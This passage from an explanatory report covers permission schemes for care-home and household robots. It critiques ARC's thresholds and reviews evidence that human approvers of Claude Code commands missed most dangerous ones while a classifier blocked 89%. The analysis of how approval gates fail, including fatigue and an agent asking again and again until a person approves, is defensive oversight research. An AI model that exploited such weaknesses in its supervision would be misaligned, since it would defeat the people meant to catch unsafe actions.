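Someone also has to decide when a robot qualifies for a permission. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that each permission cover one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot allowed to deliver meals in one care home would need a new permission to deliver them in another, or to hand out medication in the same home. If a resident asks it for insulin, it should decline and call a nurse, even if it is able to fetch the syringe.

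A grant begins as provisional, with close supervision. For a robot that delivers meals in a care home largely by itself, Eide and Holt suggest that it should become "earned" after at least 400 supervised hours, if:

- staff have had to intervene because of the robot's behaviour no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours
- the robot has followed its fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases
- no near miss, injury or more serious incident remains unresolved.

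A near miss or minor injury automatically suspends the grant, and a serious injury or any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it. The fallback procedure requires the robot to secure what it is holding, announce the problem, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait.

The limit on interventions allows only one in 400 hours, which is a small number on which to base a decision. If interventions occur at random, a robot that averages two in that time, twice the limit, has about a 41% chance of needing no more than one. A robot that averages exactly one has a 26% chance of needing two or more. An assessor could judge more reliably after 2,000 hours, but that would take one robot working eight hours a day more than eight months.

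Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated their proposed thresholds empirically. ARC is a company preprint from Wybe Labs and has not yet been peer-reviewed or adopted as a standard. Its strongest idea, which doesn't depend on the exact thresholds, is that a robot should keep its permission only while its current record supports it, because a robot that learns or receives updates may behave differently three months after its assessment. Good behaviour in a care home would also not count towards permission to operate in a private household, where there are no trained staff to step in.

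### What happens when people approve too much

AuthGuard-R's supervisors, Or's referrals to a person and ARC's responsible person all depend on somebody reading a request before answering it. The best recent measurements of this come from software. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

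A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests were harmless, careful users would approve 97% of all requests. Testing whether people are paying attention requires giving them requests they ought to refuse.

According to a secondhand account by Hyrax, Anthropic had human testers review commands, and they blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%), and its rate did not fall during the session.

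Fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start. Many testers may not have recognised the danger, or may not have read the requests closely. Shorter sessions would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Anthropic responded by letting the classifier handle most approvals. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that this became the default for several groups of customers on 14 August. Anthropic benefits when its agent works longer without interruption, so an independent test would be welcome. The classifier also missed 116 of the dangerous commands. That may be tolerable for software that can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it would be far too many for a robot carrying knives.

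### Do these figures apply to robots?

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for robots, but the general pattern probably carries over. A household or warehouse robot would also send its user many requests, nearly all harmless, while the user waited for it to finish a job. Factory workers who bypass safeguards and test drivers who stop watching the road respond to similar conditions.

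The exact percentages probably don't apply to robots. A computer command can be long and hard to interpret, whereas anyone in the room can see that a full cup is about to pass over a laptop. People may also be more careful when they could get hurt themselves. But a remote supervisor may have only a camera image, and a robot's mistake can be impossible to undo. Approval is also useless for hazards that develop within a second or two, since the takeover times in the car crashes show that even attentive people need longer.

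If each approver blocks 13.6% of dangerous requests and decides independently, adding a second approver raises the share blocked to only about 25%. In practice, the second may approve partly because the first already has, which would bring the figure closer to 13.6%. Repeated requests weaken approval further. An approver who refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of approving it at least once if the robot asks ten times. A refusal should therefore remain in force until the situation changes, and the robot should treat no answer as a refusal.

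Asking people to approve a whole task may work better than asking them about each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but about 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. Users may also have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, not because they noticed a danger. Even so, the difference supports AuthGuard-R's method of having the operator confirm one mission in advance. The gate can then approve routine steps within the mission automatically and refer only exceptions, such as entering a restricted area, to a person.

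An employer who relies on human approval should also test how well it works. The system could occasionally insert a request that the supervisor ought to refuse, while preventing the robot from acting on the answer. If supervisors approve most of these requests, the employer knows that the approval step offers little protection and can change it before anyone gets hurt.
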